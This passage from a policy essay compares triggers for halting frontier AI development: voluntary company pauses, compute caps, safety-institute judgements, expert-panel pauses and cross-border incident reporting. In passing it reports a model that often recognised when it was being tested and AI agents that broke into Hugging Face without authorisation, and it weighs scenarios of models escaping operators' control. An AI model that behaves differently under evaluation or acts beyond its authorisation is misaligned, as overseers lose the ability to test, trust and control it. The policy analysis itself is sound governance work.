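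Anthropic is also testing a short version of Amodei's waiting period. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research to make the next generation more capable. This wait is less than a quarter of the shortest one he wants the law to require. Diario TI reports that Amodei describes these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

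The AEGIS draft requires an imminent risk to 51 people, and the companies all acted on far less. OpenAI acted because it could not rule out a capability, and Anthropic because it wanted better protection before going further. A compulsory halt can reasonably require stronger evidence than a voluntary one, because the company hasn't agreed to it. But if the legal threshold is far above the point at which careful companies stop themselves, it will restrain a careless company only in the most extreme cases.

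The companies also judged for themselves when to resume. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) credits OpenAI with an expensive decision to pause. It also reports that Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and that outside testers told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether the model was safe. OpenAI released it anyway. A pause gives people time to collect evidence, but if the evidence is still unclear at the end, someone has to decide whether to resume. OpenAI had paused because it could not rule out danger. Had it applied the same standard to the outside testers' doubts, it would probably have waited longer.

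Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop altogether if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He doesn't say what evidence would persuade him. The statement may be sincere, but nobody outside the company could tell whether the condition had been met.

### Triggers between countries

A halt in one country may push AI development abroad, so some proposals would have several countries stop at once. These proposals differ mainly in what would trigger the halt.

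| Trigger | Clarity | Timing | Resistance to evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute cap | High | Before training | Good against large secret projects; falls as methods improve |
| Judgement by safety institutes | Low | During development, if institutes have access | Hard to game with one test; open to political pressure |
| Expert panel and a short pause | Low for the condition, high for the response | Early, because mistakes cost less | Developers can prepare to catch up |
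| Incident criteria | High if the list is specific | After something has gone wrong | Weak if only the responsible country can report |

*Compute caps.* The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would forbid training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, and further training of an existing model above 10<sup>23</sup>. The main cap is a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk and a hundredth of California's threshold for a frontier model. It would therefore stop frontier training immediately, whether or not a warning sign had appeared.

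The agreement would also require owners to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, a common type of AI chip. A hidden cluster of exactly 16 H100s, running at 40 per cent of its rated speed, would need about five years to reach the cap. Someone could combine many small clusters, but that would take more people and equipment and leave more evidence for inspectors to find.

The greater threat to a cap is progress in training methods. If developers needed half as many operations each year to reach the same ability, then after five years 10<sup>24</sup> operations would achieve what had once taken 3.2 × 10<sup>25</sup>. The cap would still be clear, but it would no longer limit the same danger. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research into better methods and allow the parties to lower the caps. Research is much harder to inspect than a building full of chips,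 since a useful idea can fit in a short document. The capability levels that Amodei prefers would not be weakened by better training methods, but they introduce the testing problems that a compute cap was meant to avoid.

*Safety institutes.* The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, the 2024 proposal with the illustrative 0.002 per cent limit, would let development continue until government safety institutes judged that AI had come too close to escaping human control. If the danger turns out to be distant, this would restrict development much less than an immediate cap, and the institutes could use new tests as models changed. But "too close" is a matter of judgement, and an institute that sees only finished models may reach that judgement too late.

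The treaty would also need a rule for when institutes disagree. Suppose five institutes each have a 70 per cent chance of recognising a real danger and a 10 per cent chance of raising a false alarm, and their errors are independent.

| Institutes needed for a halt | Chance of stopping a dangerous model | Chance of stopping a safe one |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 99.8% | 41% |
| Three of five | 84% | 0.9% |
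| All five | 17% | 0.001% |

A majority rule works well here, whereas a unanimity rule misses most real dangers and would give every country a veto, including the one whose company was in the lead. But the institutes would probably share tests and talk to one another, so their errors would be correlated and a majority rule would add less protection than the table suggests. Governments could also pressure their own institutes. A treaty could reduce that pressure by having each institute submit its finding before learning the others' conclusions.

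*An expert panel.* Countries could instead appoint a standing panel of experts whose vote would start a pause of a length agreed in advance, such as three months. The panel might define danger no more precisely than the institutes do, but everyone would know exactly what its vote would do. The pause would end automatically unless the panel voted again, much as an order under the FRONTIER Act lapses without a new finding.

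A short pause makes it easier to act on weak evidence. A panel would be far more reluctant to vote for an indefinite ban, even if that were its only option. Wrongly calling one three-month pause every two years would still take away an eighth of developers' training time. Developers could also spend the three months improving their data and designs, then train a larger model as soon as the pause ended. To prevent this, the agreement would have to cover both training and preparation for it, or let the panel extend the pause if the danger remained. Countries would also fight over who sat on the panel.

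*Incidents that cross borders.* Governments might agree more easily on when to warn one another. In his November essay, Amodei welcomes White House steps to set up an incident hotline with China. A hotline is useful only if officials know when to use it, and public health has a tested model for deciding that.

Under the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations, a country assesses an outbreak against four criteria: a serious effect on public health, an unusual or unexpected event, a significant risk of international spread, and a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade. If the outbreak meets any two, the country must notify the organisation within 24 hours of the assessment. The threshold can be low because meeting it requires only a warning rather than a halt.

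A version for AI might consist of four questions: whether an incident caused serious harm or nearly did, whether a model acted outside its operators' control, whether the model or its weights could reach systems in other countries, and whether other developers' models were likely to have the same weakness. Answering yes to at least two would require a warning. The July break-in by OpenAI's agents would have met this test, because the agents acted without authorisation and their target, Hugging Face, serves users around the world. Theft of a model's weights should probably require a warning on its own, since the thief could move them abroad within hours.

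These questions are clearer than asking whether AI is "too close" to escaping control, but they can only be asked later. A government may also prefer to hide an embarrassing failure. Health officials faced the same problem, and the International Health Regulations let the World Health Organization consider reports from other sources and ask the country concerned to verify them. An AI agreement could do the same for reports from companies, researchers and the victims of an attack. It could also set a higher threshold at which a warning becomes a request to act. For example, governments could agree in advance that if a model spreads across several countries' networks, each will shut down the copies on its own territory without first deciding who was at fault.
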